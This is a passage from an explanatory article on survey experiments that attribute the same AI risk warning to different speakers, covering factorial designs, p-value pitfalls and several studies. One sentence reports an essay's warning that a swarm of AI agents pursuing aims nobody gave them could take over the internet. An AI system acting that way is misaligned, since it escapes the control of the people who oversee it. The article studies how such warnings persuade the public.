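# Survey experiments that give the same AI risk warning to different speakers

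## How an experiment separates the speaker from the message

In survey experiments on artificial intelligence (AI) risk communication, researchers show people a text about a danger of AI, then ask how worried they are and which policies they support. In one kind, everybody reads the same words and the researchers vary only the speaker, the person or institution they name as the author (many studies say "source" or "messenger"). Some participants are told that a scientist wrote the text, others that a journalist, an AI company or a government did. The researchers assign the versions at random, so if the groups answer differently, the name is the likely reason.

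Researchers run these studies to learn whose warnings about AI persuade people. Scientists, AI executives, officials and campaigners all warn the public, and opinion polls cannot show which of them changes minds. Real speakers choose their own words, timing and, to a large extent, audience, so all of these may have contributed when opinion shifts after a warning.

### Two real warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*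 (2023) credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists". On the same day, the German broadcaster DW credited it to executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

That comes close to the ideal experiment because identical words appeared under two labels, but nobody randomly assigned readers to the headlines. People who read a press release differ from people who read a broadcaster's website, and the text around the sentence differed too.

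The second case is harder to interpret. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, quoted the essay and added "Dario is right." Altman agreed in a short post at 12:30, and Hassabis in another that evening. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents pursuing aims nobody gave them might be able to take over the entire internet. It also set out a three-step plan that starts with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Musk's own words mentioned neither the danger nor the plan. If a poll had found Musk's followers more worried the next day than Amodei's readers, the difference could have come from the speaker, the length of the message,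 the channel or the audience.

Other people also spoke out that week. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). Data centers were already unpopular, and elections were 51 days away.

The speakers' motives were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies being regulated. If the public reasons as Sacks does, the same warning should carry less weight from an AI executive than from someone with nothing to sell. But the executive could just as plausibly be more persuasive, because a company that warns about its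 own product seems to speak against its interest. Researchers can find out which is true only by comparing responses to different speakers who use the same words.

Political scientists and economists have long faced this problem. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, point out that politicians may echo what their supporters already think, or supporters may adopt what their politicians say, and the two look identical in a poll. They argue that the ideal experiment varies the speaker and the message independently.

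### Random assignment and the factorial design

A computer randomly assigns participants to groups, called arms, each of which sees one version of the material. With enough participants, the arms have about the same mix of ages, political views and prior worries about AI, and of traits that nobody measured. Any sizable difference in their later answers should therefore come from the material.

Most such studies add a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one, to provide a baseline. Without that baseline, a researcher who finds that the warning causes more concern when it comes from a scientist than from an executive cannot tell whether the scientist raised concern or the executive lowered it.

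Researchers separate the speaker from the message with a factorial design, an experiment that randomly varies two or more features at once. The smallest version has two speakers and two texts, which makes four arms. In an invented example, participants read either a neutral text about AI or a warning, each attributed to either a scientist or an AI executive, and then rate their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives the average rating in each arm.

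| Invented example | Scientist | Executive | Difference between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Warning | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| Difference between texts | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The message effect is the average difference that the content makes, whoever delivers it. The warning adds 8 points when the scientist gives it and 5 when the executive does:

Message effect = (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 points

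The speaker effect is the average difference between speakers when the words stay the same. The scientist produces 1 point more concern than the executive with the neutral text and 4 points more with the warning:

Speaker effect = (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 points

The interaction is the amount by which one effect depends on the other feature:

Interaction = 8 − 5 = 3 points

Subtracting the other way, 4 − 1, gives the same 3 points. So the warning works better from the scientist and, equally, the choice of speaker matters more for a warning than for a neutral text.

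Suppose nobody ran the experiment, and in real life the scientist issued the warning while the executive published the neutral text. An observer would compare 58 with 49 and might attribute the whole 9-point gap to the speaker, though most of it comes from the text. If the roles were reversed, the observer would compare 54 with 50 and might conclude that executives are the more alarming speakers, which is false for both texts in this example.

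For a campaigner who only issues warnings, the 4-point gap between speakers matters more than the 2.5-point average, which includes a neutral text the campaigner will never use. A study that used only the warning would measure the 4-point gap directly, but it could not show whether scientists raise concern whatever they talk about or add extra force to warnings in particular. Answering that requires estimating the interaction. With four equal arms, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a speaker effect of the same size.

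### The design at work on another subject

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst ran a large experiment of this type in October and November 2020, with over 13,000 American participants. The subject was immigration, so the results aren't direct evidence about AI, but they show that the method can separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

The researchers took one speech by Barack Obama and one by Donald Trump, each containing proposals to protect immigrants and to curb illegal immigration. They cut a pro-immigrant clip and an anti-immigrant clip from each speech and hired an actor to record the same four passages. Some participants heard the president, and others heard the actor, who was introduced only as reading from a presidential speech. Two other groups heard Obama or Trump give a ceremonial Thanksgiving speech with no immigration content, to test whether merely hearing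 a president's voice shifts opinion. A control group heard no recording.

Compared with the control group, the presidents' immigration speeches moved beliefs by roughly 2 to 8% in the direction of the speech. In nearly all cases, most of this movement also appeared when the actor read the words, so it came from the content. The ceremonial speeches had no detectable effect. The president's identity added to the effect only when he argued against his party's line to its own supporters (Trump speaking for immigrants to Republicans, or Obama speaking against them to Democrats). In those cases, the speaker accounted for 44 to 60% of the change.

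Afrouzi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a speaker's influence is the product of how unexpected the message is from that speaker and how reliable the listener finds the speaker. A surprising statement from someone the listener finds completely unreliable should therefore have no influence. Applied to AI, the model would help to explain why executives' influence is hard to judge. Musk's endorsement of a slowdown was a surprise, while Amodei had been writing about AI risks for years, and listeners disagree about how far to trust either. It is not yet known whether the model holds for AI warnings, and presidents benefit from party loyalty that AI executives mostly lack.

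Using an actor also solved an ethical problem. Researchers who attribute the same text to two people are usually lying to some participants, but the actor let this team avoid any false attribution. Research on AI could also avoid it by using the 2023 extinction statement, because both scientists and executives signed it and a researcher could truthfully name either as a signatory.

### Whether participants notice, and who they are

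A speaker's identity can only affect people who notice it. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* is a field study of signs encouraging residents of a university building to take the stairs. Attributing the sign to a doctor and a medical journal worked no better than attributing it to a student and Facebook. Residents may never have looked at the attribution, or they may have believed every sign equally because the university had approved them all. Survey researchers guard against the first problem with a manipulation check, a question that asks participants who the speaker was. If most participants cannot answer, a null result is weak evidence about whether speakers matter.

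Where participants do notice, effects can be sizable. Researchers often express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare studies that use different scales. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that a credible speaker had an average advantage of 0.35 or 0.42 SD over a less credible one, depending on the statistical model. If the SD in the invented example were 25 points, the gap would be about 9 or 10 points, compared with 2.5 in the table. These figures probably overstate the effect for AI warnings, because they describe attitudes measured immediately after the message and because researchers in this field often choose a sharp contrast between speakers, such as a respected newspaper and a tabloid.

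The same meta-analysis found that the effect varied with people's prior knowledge and the strength of their existing attitudes. A characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller is called a moderator. For AI warnings, the obvious candidate is baseline trust in scientists, companies or government. Researchers have to ask about trust before participants see any message, because the message might change the answer. They also cannot assign trust at random, so if a scientist's warning moves trusting people more, the cause may be trust or something that goes along with it, such as education.

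### Credibility, concern and policy support

Studies of speakers measure different outcomes, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about another.

Perceived credibility is how believable participants find the message or its speaker. Researchers divide it into slightly different components. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, define the credibility of scientists as competence, integrity and goodwill, while other work uses expertise and trustworthiness. Concern is how worried participants are about the danger. Policy support is whether they want a government or company to take a specific action, such as pausing development. Some experiments don't measure policy support. For example, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) lists measures of credibility and fear of AI but no policy question.

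A more credible speaker does not necessarily make people more concerned. Participants may fully believe the scientist but learn nothing new because they were already worried. They may also judge the argument on its merits and pay little attention to the speaker. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes a family of theories in which people who are willing and able to think a message through respond to its content, while others rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's credibility. If the message is reassuring, a more believable speaker should make people less worried. The paper also cites a finding by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that people's ratings of how persuasive a message is predict its actual persuasiveness no better than chance. Persuasiveness and credibility are different ratings, but the finding is a good reason to measure concern directly.

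People who are concerned about a risk may still not support a policy to address it, because they also have to think the policy would work. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation that studied emotional appeals about existential risk from AI with 1,200 American participants. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how large people judged the risk to be. Conveying that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more than fear for whether people supported it.

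In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), liberal participants liked specific rules for AI, but some expected companies to flout them or government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), trust in government was associated with more support for regulating AI, and trust in companies with less. A warning from the government might therefore change support for regulation without changing concern about AI, by reminding people who would be doing the regulating.

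Most surveys don't measure whether a message leads people to act. Druckman describes climate change research in which messages about health and food risks increased support for clean energy policy, while similar messages in a parallel experiment made people less likely to join a climate advocacy group.

### A proposal from 2023

The idea of testing how the speaker affects responses to AI risk warnings came up soon after the CAIS statement on extinction risk. In August 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities published *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss, 2023), a follow-up survey that asked 1,101 Americans for their view of the statement and analyzed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Moss warned that these explanations might be rationalizations, because people may not know why they hold a view. This supports using experiments, since few people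 would write that they had rejected a warning because of who gave it.

A reader with the username SiebeRozendal suggested in response that people might mainly ask themselves whether "people like me" are concerned about AI. If so, the reader added, it would be a problem that "nerdy white men" deliver most of the warnings, and the movement should find more varied messengers.

Moss replied the next day that an experiment on whether attitudes differ depending on the messenger would be "relatively straightforward to run". But Moss doubted the reader's hypothesis that male speakers had put women off, because women in Rethink Priorities' surveys were more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more likely to expect harm from AI.

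The survey evidence on this point is weaker than it looks because it compares women's views with men's, while the hypothesis is about how their views would change with a different speaker. Women could be more worried than men for unrelated reasons and still respond more strongly to a warning from a woman. Testing the hypothesis requires randomly assigning the speaker. Researchers did this in a 2025 survey of Americans, but they compared a scientist with a journalist, on AI's environmental impact.

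## A scientist or a journalist: a US experiment on AI's energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran that survey as a pre-registered experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They tested the danger posed by AI's electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions. None of the 2,142 participants read anything about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

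The researchers concluded that the choice between a scientist and a journalist "had minimal impact". That conclusion is sound for beliefs about AI and the environment but less certain for support for regulation. The two speakers were also more alike than readers might expect from the labels "scientist" and "journalist".

### What participants read

Participants in four arms each read one paragraph. Two arms read a warning and two read a positive text, and the team credited each text to science in one arm and to the news in the other. The fifth arm, the control group, read nothing.

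According to the warning, the energy demands of AI "could rival those of entire nations". If AI handled every Google search, it would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. Worldwide consumption by AI could grow by 85 to 134 terawatt-hours, comparable to the needs of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden. The scientist version attributed these figures to "an analysis recently published by a scientist" and introduced the second estimate with "the scientist further notes". The news version used "a recent news article" and "the news further notes" instead. The only other difference was the link under the source.

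The figures come from a 2023 commentary in the journal *Joule* by Alex de Vries, then a PhD candidate in Amsterdam. The news version linked to a Euronews article about the commentary, *Soaring demand for AI could see the technology consume enough energy*, in which Hurst (2023) added that the Google scenario was unlikely in the short term. The researchers left that caveat out of both versions.

The positive text said that AI could cut the energy use of US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The team again credited either "a recent scientific study" or "a recent news article".

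Although the abstract refers to a "journalist", participants only read about a news article, with no reporter's name and no outlet unless they followed the link. The scientist was also anonymous. Neither speaker addressed the participants directly, because the research team narrated all four texts and only cited a source. A researcher at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada had introduced the study on an opening page, so participants may have trusted any information that came from a university, as residents may have done with the signs about taking the stairs. A signed article or a video would have made the speaker much more prominent.

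### Sample, scales and regression

The team recruited Americans on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and offered them 75 cents for a survey of about five minutes. They collected 2,300 responses, then removed the fastest 5% in each arm and anyone who failed a final question about which two subjects the study had examined. This left 426 to 431 people in each arm.

The team planned to keep only participants who picked both "Environment" and "Artificial Intelligence" in that final question. But the texts affected the answers, so this rule would have removed different kinds of people from different arms. The team therefore also accepted "Artificial Intelligence" combined with "Employment" or "Media Bias", which kept 111 people whom the original plan would have excluded. They published both sets of results, which are mostly similar.

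The abstract calls the sample representative of the United States, but the researchers describe screening only for English fluency, location and a good record on Prolific, and 18% of the control group paid for an AI chatbot. The control group was also slightly hopeful about AI's effect on the environment, with an average rating of 8.5 on a scale from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive). In a poll the same autumn, AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), Americans were nearly twice as likely to say that AI would hurt the environment as that it would help. The questions differ, so this is only a rough check, but the participants look friendlier to AI than the public. Random assignment still makes the comparison between arms fair, though the warning might have a smaller effect on a public that is already more worried.

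Most outcomes used a scale from -100 to 100. Participants rated how AI would affect the environment, their life, their work and humanity. They also rated how much they agreed that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation and that government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling. Other questions covered household appliances and future use of chatbots. Participants were not asked how worried they were, so beliefs about AI's impact are the closest thing to a measure of concern. The researchers mention the messenger's perceived credibility among their outcomes, but the questionnaire has no question about it.

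To estimate the effects, the team used a linear regression:

Answer = a + b₁(warning, scientist) + b₂(warning, news) + b₃(positive, scientist) + b₄(positive, news) + controls + error

Each term in brackets equals 1 for people in that arm and 0 for everyone else, so each b is the average difference between that arm and the control group. The control variables include demographics, earlier AI use and baseline trust in scientists, news media and social media. They account for differences between people that are unrelated to the texts, which makes the estimates more precise. The speaker effect for the warning is b₁ − b₂.

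### The text moved beliefs and the speaker did not

The table gives the four differences from the control group, in points, for five of the 14 outcomes.

| Outcome | Warning, scientist | Warning, news | Positive text, scientist | Positive text, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | -28.4 | -30.4 | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI's impact on humanity | -10.1 | -10.9 | -0.7 | +4.3 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 | -2.5 | -6.0 |
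| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | -4.5 | -8.1 | +14.5 | +16.4 |
| Future use of AI chatbots | -9.4 | -9.2 | -1.8 | +0.8 |

On the environment, the warning had a slightly stronger effect when it came from the news, and the positive text worked equally well from either speaker. The warning and the positive text produced answers about 50 points apart, averaged over the two speakers, while the difference between the scientist and the news, averaged over the two texts, was less than 1 point.

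The 50-point figure is probably inflated. Right after reading, participants in the message arms rated AI's environmental impact "according to the text" on the same scale from -100 to 100. Their average answers were above 70 for the positive text and below -70 for the warning. Shortly afterwards, they were asked nearly the same question about their own beliefs. Some may have stayed close to the number they had just given, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The control group wasn't asked the first question. Participants in the message arms were asked it whichever speaker they read, so it doesn't explain why the two speakers had similar effects.

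The warning was about electricity, but it also worsened people's general view of AI. Their expectations of what AI would do to humanity fell by about 10 points, and they planned to use chatbots less. The results for the scientist and the journalist were again within a point of each other. These findings are little evidence of how people would respond to a warning that AI might kill them.

Effects this large show that participants read the texts, but they might still have skipped over the attribution. As a manipulation check, the team asked whether the text had mentioned scientists, social media or news media as the source, but they do not report the answers. When asked about the study's topics, people in the news arms were more likely than those in the scientist arms to combine AI with media bias, so the attribution seems to have registered with some of them. The check itself may have helped,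 because it made everyone in the message arms think about the source just before the main questions, a reminder that ordinary readers don't get.

### A significant result in one arm only

Support for stricter regulation was already fairly high in the control group, at 41.7. The warning added 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and 3.3 when it came from the news. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the text had no real effect, was 0.018 for the scientist and 0.319 for the news. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only the scientist's result meets that threshold, but this isn't enough to conclude that warnings from scientists build support for regulation and warnings from journalists don't.

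That does not follow, because each p-value compares one arm with the control group, not the two arms with each other. The mistake is common. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 neuroscience articles from five leading journals and found the mistake in 79 of the 157 articles where it could have occurred.

A blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. Only the effect of 25 is statistically significant. The difference between the two effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be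 chance.

Brodeur and colleagues give no p-value for the gap between speakers on regulation, but their standard errors are enough to estimate one. The gap is 7.6 − 3.3 = 4.3 points. Unlike the two experiments in the blog post, these arms share a control group, whose random variation cancels out in the subtraction. The standard error of the gap is therefore about 3.2, roughly the same as for each arm alone. That gives a p-value of about 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 11, so the data are compatible with a scientist's warning adding anywhere from 2 points less support to 11 points more than the same warning from the news.

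Comparing significance levels would also suggest other patterns that may not be real. The warning significantly reduced support for subsidies when it came from the news (p = 0.018) but not when it came from a scientist (p = 0.197). By this comparison, journalists would be better at turning the public against subsidies, and scientists would be better at turning it toward regulation.

The researchers write that the warning's effects on people's expectations for their own life and work were "especially the case" with the news as the source, citing p-values of 0.036 and 0.034 for the news against 0.104 and 0.188 for a scientist. But comparing these p-values doesn't test whether the speakers' effects differed, and the gaps between the speakers are only 1.7 and 3.0 points, both smaller than their approximate standard errors.

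The 7.6-point result is also less reliable than its p-value makes it seem. When the team followed the registered exclusion rule and dropped the control variables, the result fell to 5.8 points (p = 0.102), and the gap between the scientist and news conditions shrank to 2.4 points.

Still, the speaker may have mattered a little for regulation. People who read the positive text also supported regulation more if it cited scientists, by 3.5 points. Averaging the two gaps gives a speaker effect of 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.09. The message effect on regulation, comparing the warning with the positive text, is 9.7 points, so the estimated speaker effect is about 40% as large, against 2% for beliefs about the environment. With so many outcomes, a p-value of 0.09 is weak evidence, and the true effect could well be zero, but the estimate is too imprecise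 to call the effect "minimal".

There is no sign that having a scientist as the speaker strengthens warnings in particular. The interaction (4.3 − 3.5) is less than 1 point, although its margin of error is even wider.

### One fridge in 28 comparisons

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the speakers directly and report a significant difference for only one outcome, whether participants would rather buy an AI-enabled fridge or a traditional one. The positive text moved them toward the AI-enabled fridge by 16.8 points when it cited scientists and by 7.7 points when it cited the news, a gap of 9.0 points (p = 0.036).

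How often would chance alone produce something like this? The appendix lists 14 outcomes, and for each of them one can compare the speakers twice, once for the warning and once for the positive text. That makes 28 comparisons. If the speaker never mattered, each would have a 5% chance of coming out significant anyway, so the expected number of false positives is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one would be:

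1 − 0.95²⁸ = 0.76

Even with only one comparison for each of the 14 outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51, assuming independent tests. A single significant result is therefore about what one should expect if the speaker made no difference.

The comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions, and someone who wants a smart fridge probably wants a smart thermostat too. Bland explains in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* that correlation between outcomes lowers the chance of at least one false positive, so 0.76 is too high by an unknown amount. *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons* includes a table of the p-value thresholds that keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. For four outcomes with an extremely high average correlation of 0.9, the threshold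 is 0.032. The fridge result would miss that threshold even if the researchers had asked only about the four appliances and compared the speakers only once for each.

The team's registered plan was to test whether the speaker changed the effects on five outcomes: beliefs about the environment, future chatbot use, thermostats, regulation and subsidies. The fridge was not part of this planned test either. The team found no significant speaker effect on any of the five.

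The strongest reason to take the fridge result seriously is that scientists also had an advantage for the other three appliances. After the positive text, it was 8.1 points for thermostats (p about 0.07), 6.2 for washing machines and 2.0 for security cameras. Scientists may be slightly better at recommending appliances. But if the scientist group happened to include a few more people who like gadgets, all four differences would shift in the same direction, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. These differences also followed the positive text, not the warning. After the warning, the gap between speakers for the fridge was 0.2 points.

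The researchers write in their discussion that the messenger's identity "generally did impact" the effects of the texts. This contradicts their results and abstract, so the word "not" is probably missing.

### How different the two speakers were

Before reading anything, participants rated their trust in information from different sources on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group gave scientists an average of 74 and news media 47. If people simply believed a claim in proportion to their trust in its source, the scientist should have moved beliefs much further than the journalist. The near-tie on the environment is therefore more informative than it would be if participants trusted both speakers equally.

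However, some of the scientists' authority may have carried over to the news versions. The researchers describe the news condition as "news media reporting on scientists' findings". The text that participants read did not mention any scientists, but the warning linked to an article by Hurst that begins "An academic has crunched the numbers". The positive news text linked to an article on the trade site Utility Dive. The version on a sister site, Smart Cities Dive, credits the figures to a peer-reviewed paper by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team does not report how many people clicked the links, but even those who didn't could have guessed that a number like 29.2 terawatt-hours came from research.

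How much this authority influenced participants depends on how closely they read. *Source cues in online news* (Kang, Bae and colleagues, 2011), an experiment with 231 people, varied the credibility of both the outlet that delivered a story and the original source behind it. Readers who were highly involved with the story considered both, while less involved readers relied mainly on the outlet. Many people taking a five-minute survey for 75 cents were presumably less involved and would have noticed only "a recent news article". If so, borrowed authority explains only part of the near-tie.

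Jones and Haga (2025) made a somewhat similar comparison outside AI in *You Understand, So I Understand*. They told 291 Americans about made-up discoveries, such as stalactites that hum, and credited the report to either a local newspaper or an academic journal. Both versions mentioned scientists. The outlet made no significant difference to whether people believed in the discovery (p = 0.46). This is consistent with the idea that people believe a newspaper as readily as a journal when scientists are involved, but the study had no version without scientists for comparison.

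To test whether the news version persuades people by borrowing authority from research, researchers would need a version that clearly rests on no research, such as a columnist's opinion. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues compares hearing a finding from a scientist with hearing the same finding secondhand. This comparison is useful because many people learn about AI's energy use secondhand, and it suggests that the finding is almost as persuasive that way.

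The experiment is a poor guide to how people respond to speakers with a stake in the matter. An AI company, a campaigner or a government might have an interest in how much electricity people think AI uses, but a scientist or a news outlet has no obvious one. Hardly anyone would be surprised by a warning about energy use from either of them. In terms of the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, the experiment varied how reliable the speaker seemed and left surprise nearly constant, whereas a warning from an AI executive would change both.

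The experiment could also have missed small effects, because the researchers chose group sizes to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations. And an average near zero can hide opposite reactions. People who distrust scientists might have discounted the scientist's warning while others gave it extra weight. The researchers had planned to check whether trust in scientists and in the news changed the effects, but left that analysis for future work.

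## Other experiments that assign speakers at random

At least two other studies have randomly varied the speaker in texts about AI's effects or dangers. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) presents a US survey that covered racial bias in automated decisions, job automation and the social effects of the large language models behind chatbots. In China, Zhang compared six speakers, including an AI, on risks labelled "visible" and "invisible" in the dataset's description.

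Both designs are broader than the energy experiment, one covering more dangers and the other more speakers. But the abstract of the first study and the dataset page of the second contain no estimates, so we can't yet tell from either whether the speaker matters.

### Three subjects in one US survey

Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Shir Raviv first systematically analyzed US media coverage of AI. They also studied how politicians and other prominent people signal to the public which position to take. They then ran a pre-registered experiment within a representative US survey, in which they randomly varied the content and source of media messages and measured support for policies that regulate AI.

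Mitts and Raviv do not name the speakers in their abstract or give the number of participants. Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a July CV, with a link to a draft. The direction and size of any speaker effect remain open here, and the design alone is no reason to expect an effect.

The design has some advantages over the energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. Mitts and Raviv chose subjects that the media had covered heavily in the previous year, which probably made their texts more like the messages people actually see.

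With three subjects, the researchers can check whether a speaker's effect is the same for different dangers. People might defer to an economist about job losses but not about racial bias. Suppose that attributing a text to an economist instead of a politician raises support for regulation by 9 points when the text is about jobs but has no effect for the other two subjects. The average effect would be 3 points, which doesn't match the effect for any single subject.

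The texts may not all have been warnings. Mitts and Raviv note that some news articles praised AI's promise while others described its dangers, so they may have compared optimistic texts with critical ones. If they did, and paired every text with every speaker, they could also estimate the interaction between speaker and type of text, and learn whether a speaker adds more to a warning than to an optimistic text.

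Besides opinions, they measured "quasi-behavioral" outcomes, which usually means that participants make a small choice during the survey, such as whether to sign a petition. The abstract does not specify the choices, but two experiments registered in 2026 illustrate what researchers use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to record whether people opt in to upskilling (learning new skills for work). Such choices require more of people than moving a slider does, but they are still very different from voting or campaigning.

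The study is also getting old for a fast-moving subject. The abstract dates from 2024 and describes news coverage from 2022 and 2023, when most people had only just heard of chatbots. Even a precise estimate from then might not hold now that the public has seen AI executives call for a slowdown.

### A senator's name on an AI policy

Mitts and Raviv wanted to learn whether debate about AI regulation might become politicized. In a politicized debate, people judge a proposal partly by which party's politicians support it, and the same politician's support can attract some people and put off others.

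In June 2026, the polling company Verasight tested the effect of naming the speaker, using a policy proposal instead of a warning. For *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), it asked 1,690 American adults about a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing politician, to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Only one randomly chosen group saw Sanders's name in the question. Support was 64% in that group and 69% in the other. Among Republicans, it was 48% with the name and 59% without.

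Verasight reports no significance test for either gap. If the two groups were equally large, the overall 5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, including the effect of weighting implied by the published margin of error. The p-value is then about 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 to 10 points.

The gap among Republicans is bigger, but so is its uncertainty, because there are fewer of them. If they made up a third of each group, the standard error of their 11-point gap would be about 5 points. Everyone else's support would have fallen by about 2 points:

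Overall drop = (1/3 × 11) + (2/3 × 2) = 5 points

The name seems to have reduced support for the plan more among Republicans (by 11 points) than among other people (by 2), as one would expect. But the difference between these reductions has a standard error of about 6 points, so this survey doesn't establish that the effect was larger among Republicans.

The test also compares a named speaker with no speaker. Some people in the unnamed group may have recognized the plan as Sanders's, which would make the name's true effect larger than the measured gap. Without a second politician, the test cannot show whether Republicans were reacting to Sanders or would dislike any politician's name on the plan.

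Verasight's question described no danger, and Verasight did not measure whether Sanders's name changed anyone's concern, so the result does not show how Republicans would respond to a warning about AI from him. People can object to handing half of a company to the public because they distrust Sanders's economics, and still believe him about a danger.

### Six speakers on Chinese social media

Zhang ran the Chinese experiment in April 2026 with adults from Wenjuanxing, an online survey panel. Each participant saw one mock post about an AI risk in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. They had to look at it for 40 seconds. The post's source was an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or "science key opinion leaders", which roughly means influencers who talk about science.

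Half of the conditions used a visible risk and half an invisible one. The dataset's description does not define these terms or identify the dangers, so "invisible" cannot be assumed to mean an AI takeover. A visible risk might be a self-driving car crash, and an invisible one might be an algorithm that scores some job applicants lower without their knowledge.

Six speakers and two kinds of risk make 12 groups, and Zhang assigned each participant to one of them. Averaged over the 635 people who passed the quality checks, the groups have about 53 members each, but researchers can combine them in different ways:

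| Comparison | People on each side, on average | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker with another, both kinds of risk combined | 106 | Speaker effect |
| Visible with invisible risk, all speakers combined | 318 | Message effect |
| One speaker with another, for one kind of risk | 53 | Speaker effect for that kind of risk |

The most interesting question for this design is probably whether the speaker matters more when the risk is invisible. People can judge a car crash for themselves to some extent, but they have to take somebody's word for a danger they can't observe. In an invented example, warnings from scientists cause 0.6 points more fear than warnings from AI companies when the risk is invisible, but only 0.2 points more when it is visible, so the interaction is 0.4 points. The groups may be too small to detect an interaction of that size.

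Comparing six speakers also increases the risk of false positives. If the speaker made no difference, testing all 15 pairs at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.75 false positives for each outcome. Zhang's analyses include an ANOVA (analysis of variance), which can test all six averages at once. A significant result would show that at least one speaker differs from the others, but not which one.

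Real Weibo posts show the account name above the text. If the mock posts did too, the speaker was easier to notice than "a recent news article" in the middle of a paragraph. The forced viewing time also gave people a chance to read the whole post. But few people study a Weibo post for 40 seconds, and those who read closely may rely more on the argument and less on the speaker than ordinary users do. Zhang's list of measures includes attention checks but no manipulation check on whether participants remembered the speaker.

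### What the Chinese measures can show

Zhang measured trust in AI and trust in science before and after the post, and can use the earlier answers to check whether baseline trust is a moderator.

The second set of answers lets researchers measure how a warning affects trust. A scientist who warns about AI might persuade people but also reduce their trust in science, and a study that measured only concern would miss that loss.

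However, all 12 groups read about a risk, and there was no control group without a post. If trust in AI fell by 0.3 points on average, the posts might have caused it, or people might simply answer differently the second time. Comparing the changes between two speakers gets around this, because anything that affects both groups equally cancels out:

Speaker effect on trust = (after − before) for speaker A − (after − before) for speaker B

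If trust in AI fell by 0.4 points after a scientist's post and by 0.1 points after a company's, the speaker effect (scientist minus company) would be −0.3 points, regardless of how much of each fall came from asking people about their trust twice.

Zhang's data can show whether people who trust science react differently to scientists, but not whether people who trust the government react differently to government speakers, because the key variables don't include trust in governments, companies or the media. The second test would have been useful because *How can social trust systems reduce the public's AI risk perception?* (2025), a Chinese survey, linked trust in government as well as in scientists with lower perceived risk from AI.

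The list also includes the perceived credibility of the information and fear of AI, but only trust has separate measures from before and after the post. So the experiment can show whether people were more afraid after a post from scientists than after one from an AI company, but not whether either post increased their fear. "Fear of AI" is also broader than worry about the risk in the post.

Among Zhang's planned models is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. One natural chain would run from the speaker to credibility and from there to fear. For example, imagine that scientists score 0.5 points higher than companies on credibility, and that each extra point of credibility goes with 0.4 points more fear:

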